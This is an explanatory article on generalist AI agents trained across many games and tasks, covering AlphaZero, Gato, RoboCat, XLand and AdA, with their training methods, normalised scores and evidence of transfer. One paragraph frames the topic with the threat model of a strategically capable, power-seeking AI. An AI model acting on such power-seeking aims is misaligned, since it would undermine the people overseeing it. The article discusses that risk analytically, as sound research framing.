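# Generalist agents trained across many games and tasks

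## What is a generalist agent, and how is broad competence measured?

A generalist agent is a single AI system that performs many different tasks with one trained neural network. It might play several dozen video games, stack blocks with a robot arm and answer questions in text. Most famous game-playing programs are not generalist agents. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random play, given only the rules, and became stronger than any human at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It was tested against champion programs rather than people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish without a loss.

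But no single network played chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues ran the same learning procedure separately for each game, with nearly the same settings, and got three networks. Each started from random numbers, so nothing the chess network learned helped with Go. According to *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's 2018 account of the finished system, training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The same account calls AlphaZero "a single system", which is true only of the learning procedure, not the trained player. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero could not take up another game without restarting its training.

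### How agents learn

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. In tic-tac-toe, an example from the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), the environment is the board and its rules, the observation is the current position, and an action is placing a mark. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. For tic-tac-toe, the policy could be a table with a row for every position. Go has far too many positions for a table, so agents use a neural network instead. The network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. There are far fewer weights than positions, so, as Plaat explains, the network has to generalise from the positions it was trained on to new ones. Two tasks share weights when the same trained network performs both.

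Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The environment returns a reward (in chess, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In AlphaZero, the network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search uses both to look ahead along promising lines and produces revised move probabilities. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the actual result *z*. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)², the squared error in the predicted result, and to bring the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search. Silver and colleagues repeated this adjustment 700,000 times for each type of game.

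Behaviour cloning trains a network, without reward, to predict the actions in a recording, such as which key a practised Minecraft player pressed at each moment. This is far more efficient than trial and error in a game with no clear score, though the network tends to learn the player's faults as well as their skill. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of one or more others. The three trained AlphaZero networks could in principle serve as teachers for a fourth that plays chess, shogi and Go.

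Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a network that has learned fifty games might be fine-tuned on a few hours of recordings from a fifty-first. If the network has to play the new game without this extra training, the test is zero-shot. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Given a frame of the tennis game Pong and the command "paddle up", it predicts the next frame. Chess programs do not need a world model because the rules already specify the result of each move. In a video game, the agent may have to learn the model from experience, and can then practise inside the model instead of the game.

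### Five steps of evidence

Talk of "general" agents runs together an algorithm that can learn many tasks, a network that has learned many tasks, and a network that copes with tasks it has never seen. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey, keep these apart, and treat success in an unseen game as something that researchers must test separately, however many games a network already plays. If one also asks how far the unseen task lies from the training, the evidence falls into five steps:

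1. One algorithm learns many tasks, but trains a separate network for each.
2. One network performs many tasks, all of which it trained on.
3. One network performs new tasks in an environment that it knows from training.
4. One network performs tasks in an environment that it has never met.
5. Training on games makes a network better at something outside games.

AlphaZero belongs at step 1, as does DreamerV3, a later algorithm that handles more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. Such results are valuable to engineers, who no longer have to redesign the method for every problem. They don't show whether learning one task helps with another, because the networks for different tasks share no weights.

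A single network for many tasks, such as DeepMind's Gato, is harder to produce. The tasks compete for the same weights, and training on one can worsen performance on another. The network must also work out from its input which task it is facing. Even so, a large enough network could hold a hundred separate policies without anything learned on one task helping with another. Luo and colleagues make the general point that a shared network does not by itself demonstrate transfer.

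Held-out tasks, which researchers keep out of training and use only for testing, matter because an agent that has merely stored good responses to familiar situations can score very well in training and fail on a small change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for this failure in games for the Atari 2600, an old home console whose games are the most widely used test for learning agents. They altered the console's memory to make games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball.

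Every type of agent tested scored markedly lower on the altered games overall, while people coped well with them after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the originals. The Pong agents had apparently learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. This shortcut fails when the paddle stops. The paper's title overstates its results, since one of the designs, IMPALA, still averaged above human level on the altered games. Because each agent trained on a single game, the study also leaves open whether training on many games would fix the problem. Still, the results make it hard to accept a high score on a trained task as evidence of skill at any other task.

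When an agent is tested on new tasks in a familiar environment, the controls, the look of the objects and the physics stay the same. A new environment can change all of these at once. *SIMA 2* (2025), on a DeepMind agent for three-dimensional video games, therefore reports results on held-out tasks and held-out games separately, and describes the games as the more extreme test. A new game is usually a harder test than a new task, but not always. Luo and colleagues observe that a new mode of a familiar game can change the rules substantially, while two different games may have nearly the same controls and objectives. A claim about a "new game" therefore means little unless we know what was new in it. Agents built on models trained on much of the web are also harder to test, because the training data may have included walkthroughs and recorded play of the supposedly unseen game.

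A gain outside games is the strongest evidence of the five, because video games resemble one another in ways the rest of the world doesn't. The first SIMA agent could pick things up in games it had never trained on partly because, as *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) points out, most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact with objects. That convention doesn't help with controlling a robot or negotiating. Showing a gain outside games also requires a comparison with the same model trained without games. Otherwise, if a model plays games well and writes good contracts, we can't tell whether the games helped with the contracts.

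### Scores, and what they are scores against

Points in Breakout and points in Pong have no common unit, so researchers who want one figure for many games first normalise each score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (expert − random)

Here "random" is the score of a policy that picks its actions at random, and "expert" is the score of a strong reference player. If random play earns 10 points, the expert 110 and the agent 60, the normalised score is (60 − 10) / (110 − 10), or 50%. Subtracting the random score matters in games such as Pong, where *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives reference scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human. An agent that finishes level, with 0 points, therefore has a normalised score of 59%.

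The scale has no upper limit, so one very high score can distort an average. *Agent57* (2020), which describes a specialised Atari agent, reports 790.4 points in Breakout (a game of knocking out bricks with a ball), against 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human reference, which gives a normalised score of about 2,740%. An agent with this result in Breakout and 0% in ten other games would have a mean of roughly 249%, which might be mistaken for superhuman performance in all eleven games. Blüml and colleagues instead use the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging. Another remedy is to count the games in which the agent passes some threshold.

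The choice of reference player matters as well. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) reports the same result on 57 Atari games as both 14.1% of the score of the expert agents that its agent imitated and 37.6% of human performance. The "human" standard is not fixed either. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* attributes the 30.5 points for Breakout to a professional, while *Agent57* attributes them to an average human.

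Comparing an agent's score with an expert's, whether the expert is a person or a program, shows how well the agent performs but not how much it gained from training on many tasks. A generalist might reach 90% of expert level in a game because training on forty other games helped, or only because it had many recordings of that game. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the generalist with a specialist of the same design, trained only on the same data for that game.

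The original SIMA study compared its agent with both specialists and human players. On average, the agent trained on many games did 67% better than specialists trained on one game each, so training on the other games helped. On a set of tasks in the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, however, it succeeded 34% of the time, while experienced human players succeeded 60% of the time under the same strict judging. An agent can outperform weak specialists and still fall well short of people, and *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* describes the specialist's score only as what the study's methods and data could achieve in that game.

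Transfer is the effect of training on some tasks upon performance in others, and the comparison with a specialist gives it a definite size. For a given task,

transfer = score after training on all the tasks − score after training on that task alone

with the learning algorithm and the data for that task held the same. Transfer is positive if the difference is above zero and negative if it is below. The insistence on the same algorithm comes from *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018). Suppose one compared the generalist with the best method known for the task instead. Then a poor algorithm that ignored the other tasks altogether would show "negative transfer" simply by being poor, although nothing had transferred.

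Negative transfer does occur. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, found that Gato reached average human level in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design trained only on Atari exceeded human scores in 44. One possible cause is that the tasks conflict. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) describes how a change to the weights that improves one task can harm another. The network may also have been too small to learn all its tasks well, in which case a larger one would close the gap. The difference in scores alone does not show which cause is responsible.

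Researchers can measure transfer by the training time it saves as well as by score. In *Actor-Mimic* (2015), an early Atari study, pretraining a network on a group of other games saved about 5 million frames of play in each of Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, or about four days of training per game on the hardware of the time. The same pretraining seemed to slow learning in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set. The study suggests that the network may have learned nothing from the earlier games that was useful in Robotank.

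### The question at stake

Narrow superhuman skills already exist in separate systems, and the question is whether one strategically capable agent could soon combine them. Such an agent would plan over long periods, understand its real situation and be highly able in domains that confer power. The idea draws on Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, engineering, persuasion and military or political strategy as examples of such domains. These are all very different from video games like Breakout. If every skill needs its own training, an agent can acquire them only as fast as people supply a simulator or recordings for each, and political strategy, which can't be practised a million times over, would probably be among the later ones. If training on many tasks produces skill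 that carries over to new ones, each domain makes the next easier to learn, and progress could be much faster. Transfer may also matter less than either case suggests, because an agent of fairly ordinary all-round ability might simply call on specialist programs when it needs them, as a person can consult a chess engine without being good at chess.

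## What did Gato learn by imitating hundreds of specialists?

Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, is one network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats (superficially, and often wrongly), moves simulated bodies and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Most earlier multi-task agents had stayed within a single family of tasks. Gato's range prompted some forecasts that human-level AI was very near, and a much-quoted claim that "the game is over". Reed and colleagues used a fairly simple design, converting every kind of data into one sequence of units and training a network much like a language model on the result.

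### From a screen to a button press

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small units of data, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A standard tool breaks text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0. Reed and colleagues had to choose how to turn everything else into tokens. They cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered from left to right and top to bottom. A button press becomes an integer between 0 and 1,023. They put continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, on a scale from −1 to 1 and divide it into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 upwards. A torque of 0.5 is three quarters of the way up that scale, so it falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

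At each step of an Atari game, a small image network turns each patch of the screen into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. These lists enter the sequence, followed by a separator that marks the end of the observation. The transformer then outputs probabilities for the next token, the program samples one, and a lookup converts it into a joystick move or button press. The game advances, the new screen joins the end of the sequence, and the cycle repeats. A simulated body with several joints needs several action tokens per step, which Gato produces one after another before the body moves.

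Training is behaviour cloning on recorded sequences of this kind. For a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = − Σₗ m(l) · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

added up over the 512 sequences in each batch. Here p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. The mask m(l) is 1 if the token is text or an action, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the recorded player pressed "fire". If the network had given that button a probability of 0.9, the step adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it had given 0.1, the step adds 2.3. Patches of the screen add nothing, so Gato gets no training in predicting what the game will do next. It learns only what the recorded player would do next.

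Gato's training sequences contain no task labels, and some tasks are hard to tell apart. In Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, opening a window and closing it involve the same arm and the same format of observations. Reed and colleagues therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a piece of another recording of the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of a recording, where the goal is visible. All of Gato's main scores on control tasks come from runs in which it was prompted with a successful demonstration. The prompt may matter less than this suggests, since JAT, the open re-creation of Gato described in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, usually identifies the task without one. JAT did fail completely at a few Meta-World tasks, such as basketball, and its developers suspect that ambiguity about the task was the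 reason.

### The specialists behind the data

During training, Gato learned to copy recordings of games and robots rather than playing itself. Other trained agents supplied nearly all of these recordings, so somebody generally had to train an expert at a task before Gato could learn it. For Atari, a reinforcement learning agent first practised each game for 200 million steps, or about 10 billion steps across the 51 main games. The team then favoured episodes in which the specialist reached at least 80% of its best sustained score. For BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles on a grid, a scripted program with access to hidden information produced the recordings instead.

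Reed and colleagues count 604 distinct tasks, but their data table lists 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images. Several of the control tasks are variants of one another. The DM Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to balance or move, appears four times, for a total of 110 tasks: once with joint readings as the observations, once with pixels, and twice with randomly altered bodies. Another 254 tasks are levels of DM Lab, a first-person 3D environment. A single agent made all the DM Lab recordings, and it had trained on only 18 levels, so most of the levels were new to it. Most of the levels also keep nearly the same map from one episode to the next, and mainly change details such as wall colour and lighting.

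This matters for Gato's headline result, which is that it exceeds 50% of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The text and image datasets have no expert score, so the right total is about 595 simulated control tasks. The share is roughly three quarters either way. The averages for individual environments are more informative:

| Environment | Tasks | Gato's average, as % of expert |
|---|---|---|
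| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2 |
| DM Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0 |
| DM Control Suite, joint readings | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL (walking bodies with varying limbs) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen (games with generated levels) | 16 | 60.8 |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, pixels | 28 | 26.3 |

DM Lab alone probably accounts for about half of the 450 tasks. Gato did worst where it had to act from images across quite different tasks, and where the experts set a high standard.

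One BabyAI result hints that sharing a network across tasks helped. On the hardest level, Gato scored 75% with 100,000 demonstrations of that level, while two published agents trained on that level alone scored 77% and 90% with a million. The agents' designs differ, so this is at best suggestive.

### Why Gato fell short in Atari

A network the same size as Gato but trained only on Atari passed human level in 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so in 23. In the other seven games, the specialists that made the recordings were themselves below human level. A network of this size can therefore learn to pass human level in every Atari game where the specialists did, as long as it has nothing else to learn.

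Reed and colleagues think that a larger Gato would close the gap. They trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters (weights) on the same mixture, and larger networks had clearly higher average scores for the same amount of data. They had kept Gato small because the robot arm needs a command every 0.05 seconds, and the full network still took about 0.01 seconds too long. Less practice may also explain the gap, since the 51 games made up just 9.5% of Gato's training batches. JAT, at a sixth of Gato's size, averages 31.1% of expert level in Atari, almost exactly Gato's score, although the two figures are based on different experts.

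Gato's learning method may also have hurt its Atari results. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) compares Gato's score of 30.9 with 85 for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, another single network that plays many Atari games. That network also learned from recordings, but its input included the score still to come in the episode, which lets it distinguish good play from bad. It trained only on Atari, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from the method and how much from the narrower training.

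A generalist agent doesn't have to do worse than specialists at Atari, as Gato did. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that a single agent called ScaleZero, which learned 26 Atari games by playing them, had a higher mean score than 26 separately trained agents. But a few games can have a large effect on a mean, and the specialists used a different algorithm, UniZero, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure transfer between games.

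When tasks are similar, even a small network can learn all of them. Reed and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on the 50 Meta-World tasks, which all use the same robot arm, using recordings from a separate expert for each task. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on average.

### Four held-out tasks

None of these scores shows what Gato's training is worth on a task outside it. To find out, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the data: swinging up a pole hinged to a moving cart (cartpole), an assembly task from Meta-World, collecting apples in the right order in DM Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. They used the 364-million-parameter network, since repeating the experiment at full size would have cost too much, and compared four starting points:

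- pretraining on all the remaining data;
- pretraining only on other tasks from the same domain, such as other Atari games for Boxing;
- pretraining only on text and images, with no control data;
- no pretraining at all.

Each network then received fine-tuning on recordings of the held-out task, from a single episode up to 1,000.

In cartpole, the network with the broadest pretraining did best and the same-domain network came second. Pretraining only on text and images didn't help. The order was the same in the assembly task, by a smaller but consistent margin, though there pretraining on text and images did worse than no pretraining. In both tasks, the network receives positions and angles as numbers, not pictures. Since text and images didn't help by themselves, the advantage of the broad data over the same-domain data presumably came from the other simulators.

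In DM Lab, by contrast, pretraining on other DM Lab levels already brought the network close to the maximum of 19 points, so adding the other data brought no further gain. Pretraining on text and images did better than training from scratch this time, perhaps because DM Lab's scenes look a little like photographs.

In Boxing, the network with no pretraining seemed to do better than the other three. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. This is a guess, but if it is right, it's rather damning, because the same-domain network had trained on dozens of other Atari games. What it learned from them either didn't help it in Boxing or made it play worse.

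Broad pretraining was also a disadvantage in robotics. When the team fine-tuned networks to stack unfamiliar blocks in simulation, the one pretrained only on block stacking did best overall. A network pretrained only on the DM Control Suite also beat the broadly pretrained one, both before any fine-tuning and after a lot of it.

Gato learned a new stacking task on a real robot arm. Every stacking episode in its original training data showed the arm putting a red block on a blue one. For the new task, blue on green, people steered the arm with a 3D mouse and recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated demonstrations, the full-size Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). It moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never completed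 a stable stack.

So pretraining helped a great deal here, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from Atari, captions and chat. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 successful stacks by the real arm and 387,000 simulated ones, and the experiment included no comparison with a network trained on those alone. Given the simulation results, stacking red on blue is the most likely source of the skill.

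Gato clearly meets the second of the five steps of evidence, in which one network performs many trained tasks. It partly meets the third, new tasks in a familiar environment. Without fine-tuning, it stacked blocks of shapes absent from its training about as well as an agent built only for stacking, but new shapes are a modest sort of novelty, and the four held-out tasks all required fine-tuning. An unseen Atari game would count towards the fourth step, but pretraining appeared to hurt there. The fifth would require practice at games to improve Gato's text or captions, which nobody tested. The JAT paper stated in 2024 that no known work demonstrated transfer across domains. That seems slightly too strong, since cartpole and assembly gained from data outside their own domains, though only after fine-tuning and in a smaller network than Gato.

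### Why a demonstration in the prompt was not enough

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Reed and colleagues had hoped that Gato could likewise play a new game after being prompted with a demonstration. In early trials, such prompts did not significantly improve its performance in new environments.

They attribute this to Gato's context, the 1,024 tokens that the network can take in at once. A single image can take more than 100 of them. An Atari episode averages about 20,000 tokens, according to the paper's data table, so the context covers about a twentieth of a game. Gato can identify a familiar task from that much, but it is hardly enough for learning a new one.

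One remedy is to put only the relevant moments into the context. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, built an agent that searches a few demonstrations of the new game at every step, finds the 19 recorded situations closest to the current one, and takes in those along with the actions that followed. Its choice is a blend:

policy = e^(−10d) × (action from the closest recorded situation) + (1 − e^(−10d)) × (network's own choice)

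where d is the distance to the closest recorded situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. At d = 0 the agent simply copies. At d = 0.1 the copied action has a weight of 37%, and beyond that the network soon takes over. With no fine-tuning, this agent outperformed JAT in unseen Atari games and Meta-World tasks, even after JAT had received fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

Much of the agent's apparent adaptability comes from finding a good recorded action to copy. A program that only copies the closest recorded action, with no trained policy, also beat JAT. And when Sridhar and colleagues removed the copied action from the blend, their agent did no better than random play in unseen environments. It also struggled in Space Invaders and Star Gunner, whose episodes are about ten times as long as Pong's, and with simulated bodies that it hadn't trained on.

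The other obvious remedy is a much longer context, which *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested, also without success. It gave general-purpose language models prompts of up to a million tokens, a thousand times the length of Gato's context, with expert demonstrations of the Atari game Phoenix taken from Gato's training data. None of the models scored better than random play over about six seconds of the game. They tended to hold down the fire button, but a Phoenix player has to release it to shoot again. Most improved slightly with one demonstration, but further ones did not help.

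Newer models do learn from demonstrations, at least when controlling robots. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, connected GPT-6 Astra to real robot arms. The model chooses where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the joint movements. Without a demonstration, it failed all three attempts to pick up a red towel and all three to pick up a notebook. With one video of a person doing the task in its prompt, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each. It also failed all three attempts to unscrew a bottle cap without a demonstration, but succeeded in two of three with a video of a robot, and in all three when the prompt also contained the robot's recorded movements. Three attempts per condition is very few, and the towel task took 19 minutes on average. Still, Reed and colleagues wanted Gato to learn from its prompt in this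 way, and GPT-6 Astra did so without being trained specifically to control these robots.

### RoboCat

DeepMind's follow-up in robotics still used fine-tuning but covered a narrower range of tasks. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) trained a network of Gato's design and size only to handle objects with robot arms. The training covered 240 tasks, such as stacking, lifting and fitting gears onto pegs, on several types of arm in simulation and in the laboratory. RoboCat takes its goal from an image of the finished result rather than from a demonstration. Unlike Gato, it also learns to predict what the camera will show five steps later.

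The blue-on-green task allows a fairly direct comparison between Gato and RoboCat. An early version of RoboCat, trained on a limited set of building tasks, never succeeded on the real arm without fine-tuning. Its success rate rose to 82% after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations and 88% after 500, while Gato reached 60% with 500. The comparison is inexact because Gato had extra simulated practice at the task but had not trained on that set of blocks.

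RoboCat also provides better evidence of positive transfer than Gato does. Bousmalis and colleagues compared the limited version of RoboCat with the full one, which was the same size but trained on many more tasks. The full version did better on the limited version's own training tasks, whereas Gato's additional tasks were associated with lower Atari scores. The difference is probably because lifting a gear has much more in common with stacking a block than captioning a photograph has with playing Boxing. On a standard block-stacking test, however, RoboCat averaged 80%, little better than Gato's 78% or the specialist agents' 79%.

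Gato still needed new data to control new hardware. The limited version scored 0% on an unfamiliar arm with a three-fingered hand. The full version lifted a gear with that arm 56% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, and 86% of the time after 1,000.

Human demonstrations are slow to collect, so the team had RoboCat produce some of its own data. They fine-tuned copies of an earlier version on new tasks, ran them on the robots, used a separate network to identify the successful attempts, and trained the next RoboCat on the enlarged dataset. In a smaller trial, adding such recordings to the human demonstrations worked better on all four tasks than using the demonstrations alone. The team completed one round of this loop. People started and stopped the data collection, and no learning took place while the robots moved. RoboCat still performed poorly on some tasks. After 1,000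 demonstrations, it could fit the wooden shapes of a toddler's sorting toy into their holes only 13% of the time.

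## What did agents learn from XLand's generated games?

In July 2021, almost a year before Gato, another DeepMind team trained an agent without recordings from specialists. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a program that generates millions of games, and an agent that learned to play them from scratch by reinforcement learning. The team then tested the agent, without further training, on games it had never played. XLand is therefore better evidence than Gato on whether practice at many tasks carries over to new ones, although all of its tasks take place in one rather simple simulated world.

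### What XLand generates

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. The world is a walled area of floors, ramps and ledges, which the program assembles from tiles. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point. The agent sees a small first-person image and can move, look around, grab things and use its gadget. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

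Every goal is made up of yes-or-no conditions about the world. There are four relations: near (within a metre), on, see and hold. Applied to the objects, players and floors, they give 212 basic conditions, and a goal can also require that a condition be false. The program joins conditions with "and" to form an option, and joins options with "or" to form a goal. For example:

goal = [hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)] or [near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)]

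If a true condition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

reward = max over options (min over the conditions in that option)

Suppose the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere, looking at an opponent who is also empty-handed. The option that requires a purple sphere gives min(0, 1) = 0. The other option gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is 1. If the agent looks away, "see" becomes false and the reward falls to 0. The agent gets one point for each step on which its goal is satisfied, so its score cannot exceed 900.

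Simple goals can be enough to make a game when they conflict. In Hide and Seek, the seeker's goal is `see(me, opponent)` and the hider's is `not see(opponent, me)`. Players never see each other's goals. The agent doesn't see its own reward either, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

A goal in XLand can have up to three options of three conditions each, which allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. These numbers are a poor measure of variety, because swapping a purple sphere for a yellow one makes a new goal that needs the same skill. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final round of training played about 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

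### How the agent trained

An agent at the start of training learns little from most randomly generated tasks, because in some it never reaches a reward and in others almost any behaviour earns one. Stooke and colleagues therefore changed the training tasks as the agent improved, using three processes that run on different timescales.

Over seconds, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights. Before a task enters training, though, it has to pass a filter. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a policy that acts at random. The task passes only if

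- the agent rarely gets a high score, so the task is not too easy;
- the agent usually beats the random policy by some margin, so the task is not too hard;
- the random policy does badly, so luck is not enough.

Under the paper's illustrative thresholds, a task would be rejected if random play averaged 5 points or more, or if the agent scored above 450 points in any of its ten attempts.

Thresholds that suit a beginner may hold back a better agent, so a second process, population-based training, adjusts them over hours. Several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds and learning rate, and the system periodically compares them on a separate set of tasks. If one agent does at least as well as another on both hard and typical tasks, and clearly better overall, the system copies that agent's weights and settings over the other's, then makes small random changes to the copied settings.

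The team spent days training five generations of agents. For its first 4 billion steps, each generation after the first learned partly by distillation from the previous generation's best agent, which gave it a head start. The best agents of earlier generations also served as co-players.

The first two generations had an unusual reward. An agent that has satisfied its goal, but can't see its reward, risks losing points if it moves anything, which discourages it from trying things out. The team therefore rewarded change:

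self-play reward at step t = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

where rₜ is the ordinary reward. The agent gains a point for satisfying the goal, another for undoing it, and so on for the rest of the episode. This "self reward-play" teaches an agent to reach a rewarding state in as many tasks as possible, but not to stay there. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but its scores on the harder ones were poor. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

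Stooke and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing or replacing them in shorter training runs of 20 billion steps. Without the task filter, the score on hard tasks (the 10th percentile) fell by about 65%. Without population-based training it fell by about 20%, and replacing a part of the network designed to handle XLand's goals lowered it by roughly another 30%. In a separate test of the early generations, agents with neither the filter nor self reward-play learned nothing useful. The agents therefore needed tasks at about the right difficulty as well as an enormous number of them, and a program could easily pick out suitable tasks because XLand can score any attempt automatically.

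### What the scores mean

The main test had 11,746 tasks, made up of 1,678 pairings of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players. The team kept these worlds and games out of training, along with copies of the games with the colours swapped. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. The rest were impossible for people too. Most of these required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

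"Some reward" is a weak standard, however. The agent meets it by earning reward on one step out of 900, which a hider can do by standing still until the seeker comes round the corner. The agent also succeeded in every humanly possible task only on the generated test. The team designed another 42 tasks by hand, and the agent earned nothing in six of them. Two of those six required it to lead a co-player onto a coloured floor. The co-player was programmed to follow the agent, so a person could have done this by walking there.

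The paper's other headline figures are normalised scores, but the formula differs from the one used for Atari:

normalised score = agent's score / best score achieved by a mixture of reference agents

The final agent reached at least 82% of the reference score in nine games out of ten (its 10th percentile), and its median was 112%. The reference scores came from a fixed group of agents that included a policy that does nothing, a policy that acts at random, and agents from earlier in the project that had trained on simpler versions of XLand. The median therefore means that the final agent typically did somewhat better than the best of this group. It doesn't compare the agent with humans, whose scores weren't used, or with perfect play, which nobody knows how to calculate for so many games.

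The agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points on the hand-made tasks, which is at least 65% of what a perfect player could score.

### Playing unseen games

The hand-made tasks included Hide and Seek and a version of Capture the Flag in which each player has to bring the opponent's cube back to its own base. In Capture the Flag, the best fourth-generation agent could find the cube but often got lost on the way back, while the fifth-generation agent usually reached its base. In Hide and Seek, the final agent moved away from the seeker when hiding, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. When seeking, it stayed close behind its opponent and rarely lost sight of it.

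None of the agents had trained on Hide and Seek, but they had trained on games in which one player's goal was to see the other, who had a different goal. Hide and Seek was therefore a new combination of familiar conditions. Generalising to such a combination is more than Gato showed, but it is a smaller step than learning a game with unfamiliar rules.

When the agent had no ready solution, it could also use trial and error. In one puzzle, it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds, looking at the result after each change, and stopped once the arrangement was right, even though it had no reward signal to indicate success.

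In another test, the target was on a ledge with no ramp, which never happens in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind says that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it recurs, so it is hard to know how much to make of this. According to the paper, the agent also earned no reward in a hand-made task that required it to use objects to reach a higher floor, and it failed when it needed to build several ramps.

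Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent on each of a selection of hand-made tasks for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes averaged 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks. The fine-tuned agent even learned to lead the co-player, which follows it, to the right floor.

This is strong positive transfer, whereas Gato's pretraining seemed to make it worse at Boxing. But an agent that starts from scratch has only half an hour to learn to see, walk and pick things up, as well as to play the game. Much of the benefit of pretraining may come from learning these basics, which an agent could perhaps learn as well from a few hundred games as from 700,000. Testing this requires comparing agents trained on fewer and more tasks, which DeepMind did with its next XLand agent.

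### AdA: learning hidden rules by trial and error

The 2021 agent was tested mainly on how well it could play a new game at the first attempt. But some tasks are impossible to do well at first, because the player cannot know the rules. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added such tasks to XLand and trained an agent called AdA (for "Adaptive Agent") to learn them as it played.

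The new version of XLand has "production rules". When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and others take their place. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the two into a purple cube. The program can hide all or part of a rule from the player. It also adds dead ends, which use up objects the player needs, and distractors, which have no use. The goals are simpler than before, with only one condition each.

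AdA gets several attempts, or trials, at each task. A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world returns to its starting state, but AdA keeps its memory until the whole series of trials is over. Its network is a transformer that takes in a long record of what it has seen, what it has done and the rewards it has received, including in earlier trials. The 2021 agent, by contrast, did not see its reward.

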